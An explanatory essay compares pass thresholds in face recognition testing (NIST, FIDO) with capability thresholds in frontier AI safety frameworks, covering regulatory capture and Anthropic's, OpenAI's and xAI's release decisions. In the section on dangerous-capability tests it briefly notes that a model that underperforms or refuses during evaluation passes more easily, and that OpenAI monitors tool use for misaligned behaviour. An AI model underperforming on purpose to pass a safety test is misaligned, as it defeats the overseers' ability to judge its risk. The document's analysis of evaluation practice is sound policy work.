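# Who gets to set pass thresholds for AI safety evaluations

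## What a pass threshold is and who has a stake in it

A pass threshold is the test result that separates acceptance from rejection. Manufacturers, buyers and regulators have long used pass thresholds for aircraft, medical devices and voting machines. Since 2023, companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have also used them to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards before release.

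A test produces a measurement, for instance that a face recognition system misses 3% of the people it should find. Somebody has to decide separately whether 3% is good enough. Whoever sets that threshold decides which products reach the market and which errors other people will have to live with. The threshold is one part of a longer rule, the acceptance criterion, which also specifies what the testers measure, on whom and by what method.

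### Match thresholds, pass thresholds and risk thresholds

People who argue about AI tests use the word "threshold" for several different things. In face recognition, software compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. The match threshold, a setting in the product, is the lowest score at which the software reports a possible match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of this software, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that each developer picks its own scale, so one product scores from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, and that the scores are not probabilities of a match. To interpret a match threshold of 0.8, someone therefore has to measure the errors the product makes at that setting.

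The right threshold depends on the use. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes a high threshold for entry to a gym, where security is the aim, and for a watchlist of deportees, where false alarms would overwhelm the staff. For a photograph from a crime scene, it describes a threshold of zero, so the software returns its best candidates, however weak, for a human examiner to review. The false positive rate at that threshold is always 100%, because every search for someone who is not in the database still returns candidates.

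A pass threshold is the result a product must achieve to pass a test. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes standards for logging in without passwords, certifies fingerprint and face systems. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) separates the pass threshold from the match threshold, which is how similar a fingerprint or face must be to the stored one for the system to accept it. The vendor chooses the match threshold and must keep it fixed throughout the test, while FIDO sets the error rates required for a certificate. At BioLevel 2+, FIDO's most demanding level for login devices, the system must wrongly accept fewer than 1 impostor in 10,000 and wrongly reject fewer than 5 genuine users in 100.

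A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before a society or a company refuses to accept it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples from older industries. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not have a probability above one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. To test against either limit, an engineer first has to work out which test results would indicate that the risk is below it.

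Frontier AI developers mostly skip that step. The safety frameworks in which they publish their commitments use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Koessler and her co-authors, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, advise companies to define risk thresholds first and use them to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most frontier practice still used capability as a proxy for risk, with little attention to outside factors such as who might want to misuse a model. A developer can therefore state its capability threshold in detail without saying how much harm it is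 prepared to accept.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a case that the system flags but should not have, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but missed. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two trade off in a face search. The same software runs 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not, at each of two match thresholds.

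| Invented example | Low match threshold | High match threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In the database, found | 990 | 910 |
| In the database, missed (false negatives) | 10 (1%) | 90 (9%) |
| Not in the database, wrongly flagged (false positives) | 60 (6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Not in the database, correctly left alone | 940 | 999 |

Raising the threshold avoids wrongly matching 59 strangers but misses 80 more true matches. A buyer who will tolerate at most 2% misses accepts only the low setting, while a buyer who will tolerate at most 1% false positives accepts only the high one. Adding up all the errors favours the low setting, by 70 errors to 91, although it might look like a neutral way to decide.

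That sum depends on the even split of searches, however. Suppose a police force checks the faces of passers-by against a watchlist, as some in the UK do, and that 100 of 10,000 people in the crowd are on it. At the low setting, the system finds 99 of them and wrongly flags 594 other people, so six in seven alarms are false. At the high setting, it finds 91 and wrongly flags about 10. Counting missed matches as well as false alarms, the low setting now makes 595 errors and the high setting about 19, so the high setting is far better on total errors. If people agreed on how much each kind of error matters, they could calculate the best setting for each crowd, but they usually disagree about that.

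Better software makes the choice easier but doesn't remove it. Grother and his co-authors reported that error rates were about a hundred times lower in 2018 than in 2010. But for any one algorithm, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error still increases the other.

### How the rest of the rule can decide the verdict

Two bodies can agree on a limit of 5% and still reach opposite verdicts on the same product, partly because they may measure errors differently. The FIDO Alliance counts errors per transaction, and a transaction may contain several attempts, up to a maximum that the vendor sets. A phone that refuses its owner twice and accepts her on the third attempt therefore has made no error. The false accept rate covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. FIDO has a separate test and limit for impostors who use a mask or a moulded fingerprint.

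The choice of test population can greatly affect whether a product passes. NIST ran one example algorithm at a fixed match threshold and found that the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for women born in East Asia as for women born in Eastern Europe. For women born in West Africa, it was about 19 times as high as the Eastern European rate. Part of the gap comes from the database, which held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so there were more chances of a wrong match in the larger group. For that reason, NIST warns against applying the figures to other databases. Still, a vendor could pass comfortably on one of these groups and fail badly on another with the same product and the same limit.

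Whether a product passes also depends on how the rule treats the margin for error. The high setting in the table gave one false positive in 1,000 searches, an observed rate of 0.1%. That would pass a hypothetical rule requiring an observed rate below 0.2%, but one error is thin evidence. If the searches are independent, an 80% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true rate in 80% of such tests) runs up to about 0.4%, so the product would fail if the rule required the top of the interval to be below 0.2%. With ten errors in 10,000 searches, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would stop at about 0.15% and the product would pass.

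FIDO uses the top of an 80% interval, so the vendor bears the risk of a small or unlucky test, which would fall on users if FIDO used only the observed rate. FIDO also expects vendors to build to a much stricter standard than the published limit so that they don't fail by chance. At BioLevel 1, however, the laboratory needs only 25 test subjects and checks that there is no more than 1 false accept in 100. The vendor's own documented tests are the basis for the stricter figure of 1 in 10,000.

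### Tests in which a low score is a pass

In tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike most tests, a model passes by staying below the threshold. The developer wants to show that the model cannot do something, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the common methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers may show that the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model they have already judged safe. They may show that it lacks a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding beginners through laboratory procedures. Or they may have novices attempt a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps.

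Poor performance is good news in all of these, and a badly run test produces poor performance. A vendor that sends NIST a carelessly prepared face recognition algorithm hurts only itself, but a developer that tests its model with clumsy prompts, too few attempts or a version that refuses to answer gets a lower score and an easier pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 50% of a set of tasks, and that a model could do 70% with skilful prompting but manages 40% in the test. The developer records a pass for a model that is over the threshold. A capability threshold therefore means little without a statement of how hard the testers tried. The Forum accordingly asks developers to draw out a model's full ability and to distinguish what it cannot do from what it declines to do.

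Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. Each release can then look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk rises, without anyone recording a failure.

### The parties

The vendor or developer has the most obvious interest. An easier threshold means fewer failed tests and earlier sales, and a good result is also worth money. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of face recognition, announced "top performance" in NIST's latest identification benchmark under a headline about its leadership in trusted biometrics. NIST does not endorse products. But vendors do not always want lenient thresholds, because a company that already meets a strict standard may be glad to see it imposed on rivals that do not.

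The operator is the body that uses the system on people, such as a police force, an employer or a shop. It wants the system to find matches, but it also has to pay someone to check them. NIST notes that operators may set the match threshold to limit how many candidates go to human reviewers, in which case the staffing budget in effect determines the threshold. False positives can also harm operators. NIST's example is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which the US Federal Trade Commission banned from using face recognition for five years after its system produced thousands of false matches. With frontier AI, the developer is often also the operator, since the same company builds the model and runs the service.

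A testing agency neither builds nor uses the systems it measures. Its stake is its reputation, which suffers if products do well in its tests but badly in real use. NIST guards against this by keeping its main test photographs from developers, though it also depends on developers to submit their algorithms. Many members of a standards committee, by contrast, work for companies that will have to pass. The editors of FIDO's requirements have come from Amazon and the face verification company iProov, as well as from a university. Such a committee needs a threshold that its members can meet and that outsiders will trust, and those aims can conflict.

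A public authority is accountable for harm if a threshold is too loose and for cost and delay if it is too strict. It may also adopt a threshold that others set. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that NIST's draft rules for digital identity would tighten the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved and partly to align with standards such as FIDO's.

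The affected group consists of people who bear a system's errors but did not build, buy or test it. Their interests differ. In NIST's examples, a missed match at a visa office helps an applicant who is hiding an earlier refusal and may harm the country. A false match at a sports arena can get an innocent visitor thrown out, while one in a casino may get a guest free hospitality meant for big spenders. The group can also be wide. Ziosi and her co-authors cite a standard whose list for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates. For a model that could help with a biological attack, the group includes nearly everyone, most of whom will never have used the model.

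### Capture

When one party has a strong interest in where a threshold is set and the others are scattered, the threshold may move in that party's favour. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A small industry gains a great deal from a favourable rule, while each voter loses only a little and has no good opportunity to vote on the matter. One of Stigler's examples is a numerical limit on truck cargo in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*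 that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but it has since become the standard name for his idea.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it is too easy to allege capture. They define capture as the process or result by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, a critic must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate actions explain a good part of the shift. A rule's benefit to an industry does not by itself prove capture. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes upheld by the courts can be used to identify the public interest, but this isn't possible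 where no statute covers the safety evaluation.

FIDO's record shows why the demand for evidence matters. A 2017 draft set the limit on false rejects at 3%, and in 2020 FIDO raised it to 5%, which is easier for vendors to meet. But the same revision set the limit on successful spoofing attacks at 7%, where a 2018 draft had allowed up to 20% for most types of attack. Stricter spoofing checks tend to reject more genuine users, so the two changes may have been a sensible trade-off. The revision history gives no reasons for them, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard it shows only that the limits changed.

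A test, like a regulation, is captured when it is repeatedly steered away from the public's interest and towards the interest of those it should bind. Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. Stigler expected industries to seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement to save money, and they think most of the recent alarm concerns this kind. They also stress that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the rule than without it, so finding some industry influence over a test is not by itself a reason to abolish the test.

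### Five views on who should draw the line

Some people would let developers or operators set the threshold, since they know their systems and uses best. Others want testers to publish measurements and let each user decide what is good enough, as NIST does for face recognition. Bodies like FIDO work on the principle that a committee of interested parties should negotiate the threshold. Others would have public authorities set it. Koessler and colleagues, though they also advise companies, call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Still others would give the people who bear the errors a say in the threshold, or a veto over it.

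## The view that developers should set their own lines

Developers already set most of the thresholds for frontier AI, and the first argument for letting them continue is that they have information outsiders lack. A developer can test versions of a model that the public never sees, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and can watch its own staff work with the model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model is not close to being able to replace the company's own researchers. The most significant factor in that judgement was the staff's extensive use of the model in their daily work. An outside tester with a few weeks of access could not easily match that experience.

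Tests also go out of date quickly. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on the model, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. A legislature that had written a cut-off on one of those tests into law would now have to amend that law. A company can change its rules much faster. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached its ninth version in July 2026, and five of those versions date from that year. Anthropic writes there that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

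Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish, because a precise account of how a model helps with a weapon could help somebody build one. Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redacting its risk reports, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted versions. The danger is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep the decision inside the company, since governments also handle secrets about weapons. Anthropic also redacts to protect trade secrets, and readers of the public version have only a brief stated reason to help them judge what a given redaction protects.

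Finally, a developer suffers from its own mistakes. Safeguards that are too strict block harmless requests, which drives customers away. Anthropic expects some of this blocking from the cybersecurity filters on the public version of Mythos 5.1. Safeguards that are too loose put the developer's reputation, and perhaps its business, at risk. But blocking harmless requests hurts almost no one besides the developer and its customers, while the victims of a biological attack would mostly be other people. So a developer's self-interest gives it a much stronger reason to avoid excessive caution than to avoid catastrophe.

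The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, treats capability thresholds as part of a developer's own framework but does not claim that developers alone should decide how much risk is acceptable. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defends fixing thresholds before a model exists, because decisions made without them "may become more ad hoc". It prefers capability thresholds to compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computing used in training. Compute is easy to measure, but compute thresholds can miss a small, dangerous model and catch a large, harmless one. Like Koessler and colleagues, the Forum thinks risk estimates are still too unreliable for risk thresholds to be the main basis for decisions. It adds that setting risk thresholds involves "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and should follow a discussion among many parties.

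### What companies promised in Seoul and what they wrote

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. They agreed to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to assess whether their models had crossed those thresholds. They also agreed to define the thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they had reached them. Governments could therefore advise on the thresholds but not decide them, and each company judged when government input was appropriate.

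Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when METR updated its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. The omission in the other five is serious because weak testing makes it easier for a model to pass.

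Most companies describe their thresholds in words, and the wording varies by company. The table compares how four of them define a threshold for biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's definition comes from its July 2026 policy and the others from the METR survey.

| Company | Who gets the help | What they could do with it | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Enough to "significantly help" |
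| OpenAI ("High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known threats | "Meaningful" assistance, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause more harm in set scenarios | Added expected harm "at severe scale", compared with no generative AI |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | People with a scientific or technical education, or PhD-level experts | Develop known threats (the former) or novel ones (the latter) | "Meaningful uplift" |

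OpenAI and Google DeepMind both measure a model's added danger against a world before today's AI. A company that compared the same model with rival models already on sale would find less added danger. All four definitions also depend on an adjective such as "meaningful" or "severe", so somebody has to decide, close to the release date, whether the evidence satisfies it. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that they "offer important flexibility" while the science is young. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the statute refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which lets the company choose them.

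### From a harm scenario to a release decision

Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026, is a well-documented case of how a company applies sentences like these when deciding whether to release a model. It starts with a harm scenario in which a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs wants to develop a new biological or chemical weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. The team lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

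Anthropic derives a capability threshold, CB-2, from the scenario. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for that specialist, so that the team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one. The table above uses a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons. Anthropic chose both thresholds. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 and describes the change as a clarification.

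Nobody can test the scenario itself, so Anthropic uses harmless tasks that need some of the same skills. In one task, which it ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model gets a set of RNA sequences and a measured score for each. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as highly as possible. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. In another task, the model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly.

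Each test has a cut-off, which Anthropic calls a benchmark of notable capability. A score above the cut-off is a warning sign.

| Test | Threshold it bears on | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
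| RNA prediction and design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of the human scores | Above it on both parts |
| Predicting virus shells | CB-2 | Score of an existing protein model | Above it |

The model therefore exceeded the cut-offs on four of the five kinds of test. It also beat the best human on RNA prediction in one of its eight attempts. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, while noting that it was hard to be fully confident either way. But it decided that the model was below the CB-2 threshold, even though the model had exceeded the cut-off on both relevant tests.

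That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because people were told to spend no more than two or three hours on the RNA task, and a weapons programme would take far longer. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but not sufficient" and gave great weight to exercises with people. It asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

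Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this case, but notes that specialists kept a modest edge because they spotted technical problems that the model missed.

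Anthropic based its verdict on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it made overoptimistic plans, sometimes misreported the literature and presented guesses as firm figures. Anthropic judged that a team without a specialist would not catch these errors. It also suspects these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version most testers used, which modestly lowers its confidence in the verdict. Any such underperformance would have favoured release.

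Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive make "the ultimate determination" of whether the assessment in each report is adequate, then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

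The release decision was more cautious than the verdict. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and let vetted organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.1. It also kept the wider limits on biology research introduced for the previous Mythos model, although it had placed both models below CB-2. An outside rule with a single cut-off might have produced a worse result, either by blocking a useful model or by allowing its release with fewer protections.

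The process is weak because nobody outside the company can tell what result would have produced the opposite verdict. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), after Anthropic released the next version in November. He agreed that the new model was below CB-2 and thought that most such decisions were good ones, but he called them "a function of vibes" and asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without an answer, small gains can add up from release to release, as Ziosi and colleagues warned.

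Anthropic has one numerical threshold, which covers automated research. It would consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were running at double its normal rate and automation were plausibly a substantial cause, or if models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, but it redacted many of the underlying measures from its public risk report. Mowshowitz disputes the same finding for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3.

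If that estimate measures the right thing, the best guess is just below the line, but the range extends well above it. The FIDO Alliance would count the unfavourable end of such a range against a vendor. Anthropic's definition does not specify how sure the company must be. It does distinguish faster research from faster progress, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate at which models improve. Setting a number has therefore narrowed the disagreement to what to measure and how to treat uncertainty, but Anthropic still decides both.

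### What happens above the line

Companies do not usually reject a model for crossing a capability threshold. OpenAI has two main levels, "High" and "Critical", and the latter covers abilities that could create an unprecedented kind of threat. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

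It did so with much stronger protections. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored its use of tools for signs of misaligned behaviour and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. Before the launch, OpenAI said the most advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers.

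OpenAI's decision to apply its own most serious label to its flagship product, and accept the resulting drawbacks, is probably the best recent evidence for letting developers set the line. But under OpenAI's framework, a model above the line needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI also sets this second threshold by deciding what is sufficient. An outsider who accepted every test result could still disagree that the safeguards were sufficient.

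xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, takes a more numerical approach. Its framework outlines "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that it "may utilize", and METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks far more than most others do. With a published cut-off, the score settles the matter and anyone can compare the two. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report such a comparison. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework came out in August without them.

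Publishing a number clearly helps outsiders, who could not have made that comparison with a threshold of "meaningful uplift". But the company can still abandon the number, and it may be a bad one. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. The automatic grader can pass designs that would produce no working virus and fail some that might. If Anthropic had to base its verdict on that score alone, outsiders could easily check the verdict, but it might well be wrong.

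### Marking one's own paper

The main objection to the developers' view is that it lets companies judge themselves. A company that has spent heavily on a model chooses the harm scenario, words the threshold, picks the tests, weighs the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. This can go wrong even if nobody cheats, because most of these steps involve a choice between defensible readings, and the company usually has a commercial interest in one of them. If every close call goes slightly its way, the final verdict can be far from what a disinterested person would have reached.

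The rules for outside review can have the same problem. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is above its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold, it has no duty to have outsiders check the report unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requires a review, which can be public or private and cover all or part of the report. METR still reviewed part of the August 2026 report. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

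Stelling and her co-authors at the risk management organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to, and published grades for all twelve in December 2025. They based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

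Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median, which suggests that companies could write better frameworks than the current ones. That company would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds, so companies can learn much less from each other about setting thresholds than about governance.

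Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A company that has not said how much risk it would accept has given the public nothing definite to comment on. Anthropic's policy provides for feedback from its own staff and usually from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise", which is not the same as consulting the people who would bear the risk.

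In grading the companies, Stelling and colleagues looked for written commitments and did not judge their quality, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high, while a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The version of Anthropic's policy that it graded is no longer in force. The ranking also depends heavily on the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. The grades are therefore better evidence that companies have promised little than that they have made bad decisions.

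### The companies' reply

Companies can reasonably answer the complaint about vagueness by saying that a precise commitment may bind them to the wrong thing if nobody yet knows which test result corresponds to a dangerous model. The treatment of Mythos 5.1 partly supports this, since the experts found weaknesses that the automated tests had missed. But the argument only justifies using judgement, which outsiders could also do if they had the evidence.

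Anthropic also points to checks inside the company. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. At least 200 people read the unredacted risk reports, so a finding that plainly contradicted the public version would be hard to hide. These checks are less useful against a generous reading of ambiguous evidence, because such a reading breaks no rule and many employees may share it.

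The most important reply concerns competition. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Since version 3 of its policy, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. When Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

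This argument may well be right about competition, but it counts against letting developers set their own lines. If a careful company cannot hold a strict line alone, the line has to bind its rivals too, and no company can impose that on the others. Anthropic largely accepts this. It writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could fill this role in the shorter run by voluntary agreement.

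## The view that testers should measure and leave the line to others

Anthropic suggests that outside auditors decide whether a model is safe enough. Many outside testers, including NIST in its face recognition tests, prefer to leave that decision to buyers or regulators. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about the agency's tests, Patrick Grother (2026) said the tests are neither certification nor procurement. He explained that the owner of a system sets its match threshold "to implement a policy".

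A tester who sets no pass threshold gives vendors less to lobby about. They can complain to NIST about its photographs or method, but they have no limit to ask it to relax. A threshold can also give one of two nearly identical products a commercial advantage, because only one may get a certificate. Rivals may find it easier to trust a tester who only reports error rates. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* reported that NIST's programme had credibility even with some makers of the lowest-ranked algorithms. It attributed this to the agency's standing and the programme's modest size, however, so the lack of a threshold may not be the main reason.

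A better argument is that users need different things. For police investigations, NIST directs readers to a table that ranks face recognition algorithms by how often they list the right person as the top match. For boarding an aircraft, it directs them to accuracy at a high match threshold. A single pass threshold would suit one of these users and disadvantage the other.

Measurements also stay useful for longer than pass thresholds as technology improves. Grother showed results from four algorithms that compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. A pass threshold that suited the 2014 products would be far too easy now, so somebody would have had to keep raising it.

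### How NIST tests face recognition

Taking part is voluntary, and free for developers anywhere in the world. A developer sends NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers with photographs that the developer never sees. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explained that NIST supplies no training images and accepts one submission from each developer every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their software to the test. NIST still applies the four-month limit. If a program tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for the organisation that submitted it and deletes that organisation's reports.

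Developers score similarity on different scales, so NIST compares face recognition products at the same false match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly matches. NIST first runs each algorithm on many pairs of photographs of different people and finds the score that only, say, one pair in a million reaches. It then runs pairs of photographs of the same person and counts how many fall below that score. This gives a miss rate that buyers can compare across products.

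Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives an example from March 2026. By then, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to this test. At a false match rate of one in a million, Iris ID's new algorithm missed 1.08% of true matches between photographs taken at borders, ranking it 112th for that task.

A vendor cannot hide a bad result by dropping out of NIST's face recognition test. The *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which covers searches of a database, bars anonymous participation. NIST publishes all results with the organisation's name, and a developer can withdraw without trace only before NIST receives its software. Participants also agree not to bring claims against the agency over the test. However, NIST does not post results for software that is too slow to finish,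 and the software need not be a product that anyone can buy, so a police force may buy something different from what NIST measured.

### The 2019 study and the gaps that remain

NIST's best-known use of this method is its study of whether face recognition works equally well for everyone. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. These were US police mugshots, visa photographs, and pictures of applicants for immigration benefits and travellers entering the country. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so the researchers used country of birth instead for the others. They restricted that analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

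The testers kept one match threshold for everyone, as almost all real systems do. Most academic studies had instead compared how often software missed people in each group at the same false positive rate. Holding that rate equal requires a different threshold for each group, which hides any difference in false positives that people would face in a real system.

False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians. Women had more false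 positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

Grother and his co-authors did not say which of these gaps was too large. They wrote that it was "incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm", and suggested that owners measure its accuracy on their own images, perhaps with a laboratory's help. This left interested parties free to judge the results for themselves. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, stressed that well-known US government applications already used some of the best technology, and that six suppliers of search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives. Both points came from the study, which also found such differences in most of the algorithms.

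The gaps have not gone away. Grother's 2026 talk included results for one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, at a single match threshold. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550, or roughly 15 times as often, when both were born in Ghana. Biometric Update had listed Innovatrics among the developers of the most accurate submissions that March. When it announced the study, NIST (2019) observed that the most equitable search algorithms also ranked among the most accurate, but this does not mean that every highly accurate algorithm is equitable.

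NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives each algorithm's false match rate for its best and worst groups, and the ratio between them. The groups combine five regions of birth, five age bands and both sexes. NIST says smaller ratios are better but does not say what ratio would be too large.

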